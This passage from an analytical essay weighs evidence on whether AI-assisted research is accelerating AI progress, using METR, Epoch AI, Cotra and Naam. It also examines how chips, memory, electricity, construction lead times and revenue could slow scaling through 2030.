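Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplies half of the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. Better algorithms require labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

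Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the same boost produces less progress each month. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may now have to multiply research labor by about ten. Each researcher would do ten days of work in one, which is far more valuable than ten researchers who must coordinate.

Other evidence on researchers' productivity is too weak to confirm a tenfold boost. Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about 12-fold. Surveys earlier in 2026 found about fourfold at Anthropic and about twofold in a METR study, but both came with strong warnings. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using several standard economic models, Kwa estimated that coding agents give a boost of more than twofold. The estimate assumes that new code is as good and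 as concise as the old, and Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Under Cotra's assumptions, a two- to fourfold boost from AI can't account for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. Either AI boosts researchers much more than that, or something else also sped Anthropic up.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI. That change in training method could have doubled Anthropic's pace without any help from AI. Nobody credited coding agents when OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, because the agents were not yet good enough. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from RL, the leading pace should now be about four times its pre-2024 level, but each company has doubled its pace only once.

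Epoch AI's scores only partly fit this account. Even before its acceleration, Anthropic was improving about as fast as OpenAI has since adopting reasoning models. A late start with the same method would explain why Anthropic caught up, but it less easily explains why Anthropic went well past OpenAI. Anthropic may have got more out of RL, and the trend is based on too few models to rule that out.

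If a new training method explains the faster progress, the slope should rise once and then stay constant or flatten, whereas strengthening feedback should keep making it steeper. On Anthropic's index, the slope since October 2025 has been about 29 points a year. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026, a rate of about 40 points a year. That increase favors the feedback explanation, but it is based on three models.

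METR's graph also has other plausible readings. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On this reading, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain from moving to a new family of models. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace is now about double the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

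Hiring may matter as well. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. A third researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

More chips for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses chips to test ideas before a big training run. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more of these chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress through labor alone takes 3.5 times as much labor, but if compute for experiments grows equally, doubling both is enough. In that case, the doubled labor alone would have raised progress by only 46%, so AI would account for less than half of the acceleration.

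Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records. It is also debatable whether the added compute counts as a separate cause of the speed-up, since the company would have bought the chips because AI made its researchers more productive. But the distinction matters for a plateau, because if about half of the speed-up needs more chips every year, that half will fade when the company can no longer add them.

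METR and nostalgebraist both doubt that AI started the acceleration. They mainly disagree about why the pace has stayed high for a year. Further gains from RL tend to take more and more compute, as Toby Ord argued, so something may well have sustained them, and AI assistance is a reasonable candidate.

### Why has OpenAI not sped up as much?

OpenAI's models are nearly as capable as Anthropic's, so AI assistance should have accelerated OpenAI's research too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It thought agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as its measures of activity.

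*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) summarizes charts that OpenAI published in November 2026. Researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since July, and the amount of code each contributor changed had grown about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because the same tools should have had a similar effect at both companies.

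We would expect this pattern if compute limited research, because agents write more code but the chips can run only so many experiments. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that available compute had also increased substantially. So even the earlier rise in experiments may have come largely from extra chips.

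Research could still be advancing even if the number of experiments is flat, because agents could help people choose better experiments or run larger ones. But agents seem to do little of the choosing so far. eWeek reports that high-level planning was a small part of what agents did at OpenAI, and that more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

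The more serious problem for METR's conclusion is that OpenAI's ECI scores rose about as fast in the first half of 2026 as in the previous two years. Its pretraining loss fell much faster, but *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes that to two years of delayed human research and a backlog of unused compute. Perhaps Anthropic's internal models were better research assistants, or OpenAI's gains had not yet reached a released model. Until OpenAI shows a similar acceleration, the evidence that AI can double the pace of AI research comes from one company.

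Some of the growth in agent use also comes from higher spending. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's top researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, 250 working days would cost nearly $6 million for one person. dprkay suggests that such figures use public prices and that the true cost may be ten times lower. Even then, spending would have room for only a few more doublings. Better models can raise research input indefinitely in the formula, but the budget for running them is an outside input that someone has to keep increasing.

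### Agents with a research budget

In July 2026, METR published an experiment comparing AI agents with people on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, competitors try to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. They had already cut the training time to about 86 seconds when the agents started, so the easy improvements were gone.

METR first estimated how much it cost people to make progress on the problem. Two prolific contributors said that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500. It then ran agents on the same problem six times, and some runs cost more than $10,000.

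It measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent improvements were random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%, or one second.

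An agent that beats a person when each has a $1,000 budget will not necessarily beat the person when each has $10,000, even if a company runs the agent ten times. METR illustrates this with apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples faster than a person, but leaves none for a second agent. People can also reach higher branches, so their returns fall more slowly. In the feedback model, running more copies of a limited agent therefore adds much less research input than hiring more people would.

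Chips for experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the spending in most runs, although METR says its setup was inefficient and let agents run too many experiments. A cheaper setup would have changed the horizons only slightly, because the agents' improvements had levelled off.

METR's results make it hard to believe that agents by themselves were adding much to algorithmic progress in the first half of 2026. But this was one small contest, and it tested agents working alone, while a researcher working with an agent might do far better than either. Companies also have newer models than the ones METR used.

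The experiment's evidence on human contributions is more favorable to the feedback loop. The effort behind each successful contribution and the size of the gain both seem to have stayed about the same since January 2025, even though METR expected progress to require more effort over time. By some measures, training to GPT-2's level has become 700 times more efficient since 2019. If ideas aren't getting much harder to find, β is low and r is high. METR relied on two interviews and an AI model's estimates of the effort, and it calls those estimates very speculative.

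### Naam's case that the feedback is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI already helps improve itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

The case against faster progress rests on diminishing returns. Naam says that real AI research is harder than benchmarks, and that large gains on paper shrink sharply in useful work. Keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more money, chips and people. Improvements also get harder to find, so AI may have to get better at research just to keep progress from slowing. In that case, a company's agents could do more every month while its models improved no faster than before.

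This describes OpenAI's data fairly well, but Anthropic's less well. Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration dates from September 2026, six weeks before METR published its assessment. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

Naam's and METR's estimates can be compared by converting both to the strength s from the earlier formula. Naam's estimate that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Algorithms would then improve 11 to 25% faster, and overall progress would be 6 to 12% faster if algorithms supply half of it. METR's central estimate is that overall progress doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. Under the same assumption about algorithms' share, AI would be making them improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.6.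 METR's range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, gives a strength between 0.3 and 0.8.

| Source | Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Strength of the feedback (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 1.06 to 1.12 times | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Tadepalli's explanation, with a doubled pace | Under 1.5 times | Under 0.5 |
| METR, central estimate | 1.8 times | 0.6 |

Converted this way, even METR's estimate implies a feedback that amplifies other inputs but could not replace them. However, the formula gives the pace after it has settled, and Anthropic's pace may still be rising. A feedback strong enough to run away would also double the pace before raising it further, and in its first year it might look much like steady growth, as the r = 1.2 case does. So the estimates can't rule out a strength of 1 or more.

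The strength of this effect will also change as AI takes over more of the work. Cotra expects it to rise quickly because each better model can do more of the research. Cotra also says that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that agents will become good at the parts of research they now leave to people, such as choosing what to study, and that compute for experiments won't hold them back. The elasticity estimates vary too much to show whether it would.

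Feedback below 1 would still make a slowdown more gradual. Suppose hiring, spending and chips all stopped growing, and β is 0.86 as in the earlier example. With no feedback, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take 81% longer than the last. With feedback at Naam's strength, it would take 60 to 70% longer, and at METR's about 25% longer. At METR's strength, the slowdown could take years to look like a plateau.

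## Which physical inputs could still stop the growth?

AI probably can't yet speed up its own research enough to make up for a shortage of chips, power or money. Those inputs also have to grow unusually fast, because AI capability seems to rise with the logarithm of effective compute.

### Why steady progress needs exponential growth

If capability is logarithmic in effective compute, then

capability = a + k × ln(C × A)

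where C is physical compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and a and k are constants. When compute grows g_C-fold in a year and efficiency grows g_A-fold, capability rises by k × (ln g_C + ln g_A). Each equal step in capability therefore takes the same multiple of effective compute, however much a company already has.

Buying the same number of chips every year isn't enough to sustain the growth. Suppose a company's stock of chips triples in a year, from 1 unit to 3, and the company then buys 2 more units every year. Its stock grows 1.67-fold the next year, then 1.4-fold, then 1.29-fold. If chip factories stopped expanding, AI progress would fade over several years, even if every factory ran at full capacity.

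Suppose compute has been growing 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, and then compute growth drops to 1.5-fold while efficiency growth stays the same. Annual progress was proportional to ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.48, and is now proportional to ln 1.5 + ln 3, or 1.50, which is about 61% of the old pace. Compute growth would drop by roughly this much if budgets stopped growing. The price of compute has historically fallen by around 30% a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much each year.

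If algorithmic gains also need compute, as the experiments on scale-dependent algorithms suggest, the slowdown is worse. The last column of the table shows each pace applied to the recent rise of about 14 ECI points a year.

| Case | Growth of effective compute | Pace of progress | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 12-fold | 100% | 14 |
| Algorithms keep their pace | 4.5-fold | 61% | 8.5 |
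| Half of algorithmic growth depends on compute growth | 3.1-fold | 45% | 6.3 |
| All of it does | 2.1-fold | 29% | 4.1 |

None of these cases is a plateau like airspeed's, but the slower growth could last a long time. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that without a transformative commercial success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since growing 4-fold a year for six years gives about the same total increase as growing 1.5-fold a year for 20 years.

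### A forecast for time horizons

The last row of the table is close to the model that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied to METR's time horizon. They assume that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. Algorithmic efficiency then settles at a growth rate of r times the growth rate of that compute, where r is the returns parameter. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at rate g, then

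growth rate of the time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. Since γ and r are constants in this model, halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the training methods stay nearly the same and only the compute changes. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over a roughly 10,000-fold range. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling compute alone makes the horizon about 37% longer. The rise levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

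The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported in the press in 2025, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On that path, compute growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

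Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If compute growth halves, each remaining doubling takes 14 months instead of 7, so the delay grows by 7 months with each one. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that γ falls as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

The assumption about experiments makes only a small difference, at least for human researchers. If the model also counts staff, and staff numbers keep growing at their old rate, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the main model assumes there is no software feedback loop, so it can't be used to estimate how much automated researchers might soften a slowdown.

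Events in 2026 count against an exact proportionality between compute growth and time-horizon growth. The old seven-month trend put one-week tasks in about 2028, a little over a year before one-month tasks, but METR's rough estimate had already reached a working week in November 2026. Time horizons grew much faster than the old trend without a matching jump in compute growth, so something else, probably reinforcement learning, was increasing the gain from each unit of compute. A compute slowdown would still slow progress, but the dates in the forecast now look too late.

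### Chips

The global supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of them. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

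The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute keeps growing 4-fold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. Google and Meta won't give up all their chips, so this source of growth should run out before then.

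Buyers can choose among several chip designers but have little choice of manufacturer. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) lists chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. (An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.) Google's chips have become a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s and was double that of the previous quarter's shipments.

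The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. It planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and customers were still asking for more. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, partly because the equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. Replacing TSMC would therefore take longer than switching from Nvidia to Google, which a developer can do within a product cycle.

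### Memory

Chips also need fast memory to hold the model and everything it is working on, and AI agents use a lot of it. For each token an agent reads or writes, the model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, these take up about 0.33 megabytes per token at standard precision. An agent that keeps 100,000 tokens in context therefore needs about 33 gigabytes, or 40% of an H100's memory, not counting the model itself. Alderson points out in *The coming AI compute crunch* that a memory shortage has the greatest effect where demand is highest.

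Nearly all of the high-speed memory used with AI chips comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Prices show how tight supply has become. One common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, reports, and memory prices were still rising when that post appeared. Alderson, writing on a personal blog, expects large amounts of new factory capacity only in 2028. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, named the same year for relief from shortages in February 2026, in a remark collected by Tunguz, in *What if we run out of capacity?*

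Developers can partly replace memory with better model design. Storing a model's intermediate results at half the precision halves the space they need, and discarding them saves all of it but requires more computation. These savings help most with inference, where the shortage is worst, but developers can make each one only once.

### Electricity

AI chips drew tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This power comes from local utilities and, increasingly, from plants built for a single data center. A very large power plant takes two to three years to build. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in stock but no powered buildings to put them in.

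Waiting for electricity can delay a data center, but the price of electricity is unlikely to make one unaffordable. Epoch AI reports that the largest known AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, uses about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. At $70 per megawatt-hour, running it at full power costs about $675 million a year, compared with $7 billion a year for the buildings and chips when their cost is spread over five years. Doubling the price of power would raise the total by only about 9%, so companies can afford expensive substitutes such as on-site gas turbines or batteries.

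Developers can also spread their power demand across several sites, as they already do for some training runs. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* concludes that power is unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that the problem seems solvable after that. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* attributes only about a third of AI's power use to training, with similar shares going to experiments and to inference, which can run almost anywhere.

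Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). Companies can build elsewhere, including abroad, but moving a project restarts the wait for permits and grid connections.

### Construction time

Larger projects take longer, which could slow growth even if every part is available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* compiles typical wait times at each level of investment.

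| Project | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

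Longer waits slow growth because investors prefer to see the returns on one stage before paying for the next. If each stage multiplies compute by ten and takes two years, compute grows 3.2-fold a year. With three-year stages it grows 2.2-fold a year, and with five-year stages 1.6-fold. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, which would postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

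By late 2026 this hadn't happened at the leading companies. The 2025 essay started from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending, and Epoch AI now puts that growth at 3-fold. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Companies can shorten the wait by starting the next site before the last one has earned anything, as long as investors trust them. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, which shows that construction can go much faster. But chip factories have the longest lead times in the table, and the build-out has only begun to reach the size at which those lead times matter.

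### How the 2024 projections have held up

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's in scale by as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Of the limits the report examined, power looked the tightest, followed by chip manufacturing.

Chip supply still looks sufficient for the projected run. The world had about 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Running all of them for four months at 40% of their top speed would give about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, less than a third of what the run requires. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 39 times larger by January 2030, and the projected run would need about 8% of it.

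Actual training runs are harder to compare with the projection. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 at 4-fold growth a year, the largest run would have to be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It was well ahead of that path when it came out in 2025, but it is still the largest known run. Larger runs may exist, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as model size and training time. However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used far less compute, so companies may be finding better uses for their chips than one enormous run.

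The 2024 study examined what developers could build, but it also left open whether they would be willing to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### Can revenue pay for it?

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues in *The case for AGI by 2030* that spending on compute and algorithmic research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. He argues that progress will slow unless AI is good enough by then to accelerate it.

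Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If its spending keeps quadrupling every year, the annual rate will reach $160 billion in 2027, $640 billion in 2028 and $2.6 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is about 2% of the world's economic output.

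AI companies may earn the money to keep scaling. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion in August 2026, matching the growth in its compute spending. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) calculated that if AI companies' revenue tripled every year, it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to make the largest training runs look affordable.

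So far revenue has kept up, and in early 2026 the shortage of compute may have been limiting it. Todd thought Anthropic's growth that quarter couldn't last because there weren't enough chips to serve its customers. But the reply can't hold for long without a much larger change in the economy. If OpenAI's $40 billion in revenue tripled each year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029, more than any company has ever earned in a year, and $3 trillion in 2030. AI would have to do a substantial part of the world's paid work to earn that. Todd's argument and the reply both imply that this would have to happen, but they differ on how likely it is.

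AI developers depend on outside funding. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for the next year or two, but over a longer period AI remains vulnerable to a loss of investor confidence.

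The third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026, gives a gloomier view of both compute and money. AI100 convenes an expert panel every five years, and *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the latest panel's twelve takeaways. In the first, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021, but says that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints," which is shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. The panel also says that investment is unprecedented in scale and speed and is fueling fears of a financial bubble.

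The panel's position is milder than the headline "running out of road." The panel concludes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. It describes a change in the source of progress, as happened when OpenAI's gains from pretraining slowed. But moving toward reasoning relieves a shortage of text much more than a shortage of chips.

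AI100's judgment on returns is the more serious challenge. Constantin quotes its statement that AI "is not yet paying its way," since its benefits don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This is compatible with fast-growing sales at OpenAI and Anthropic, because those sales are a cost to their customers. Firms may buy AI for several years because they expect it to pay off or fear falling behind. If it doesn't pay off, they will stop increasing their budgets, and AI companies won't get the revenue that was supposed to fund the next data centers.

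### Do customers want more capable models?

AI progress could plateau because nobody will pay for the next step, as happened with aircraft speed and particle accelerator energy, even if promising methods remain untried. That depends on how the value of each improvement compares with its cost.

Suppose four successive steps in capability cost $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. If each step adds $50 billion a year in profit, the third pays for itself in two years and the fourth in 20, so companies will probably stop at the third. If each step instead multiplies profit by ten, the fourth is as good an investment as the first. Each further step was worth less to airline passengers. AI companies' revenue has multiplied as their models improved, but revenue isn't profit, and much of the growth came from reaching new customers.

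There is good evidence of demand for computation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Todd reports that chip rental prices rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of steady decline. Prices are better evidence than chief executives' remarks about shortages, because a company that sells computing power benefits when investors believe it can't keep up with demand.

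None of this shows directly that customers want better models and not just more use of existing ones, but falling prices offer a partial test. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A customer satisfied with last year's performance could therefore get it for a ninth of the price or less. For OpenAI to triple its revenue from such customers alone, they would have to use at least 27 times as much. Many customers probably spent the savings on newer, more capable models instead, though no public figures separate that spending from increased use of existing capabilities.

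Demand could also jump if models reach the level of a skilled employee. Todd estimates that an H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers with GPT-5's ability. A model that could fully replace an office worker paid $50 an hour would make that chip worth far more than its current rent, until competition or a large supply of new chips brought the price down. Such a model would justify spending that looks reckless today. But developers have to pay for the chips first, and if the necessary ability is two or three tenfold increases in scale away, investors may give up before anyone reaches it.
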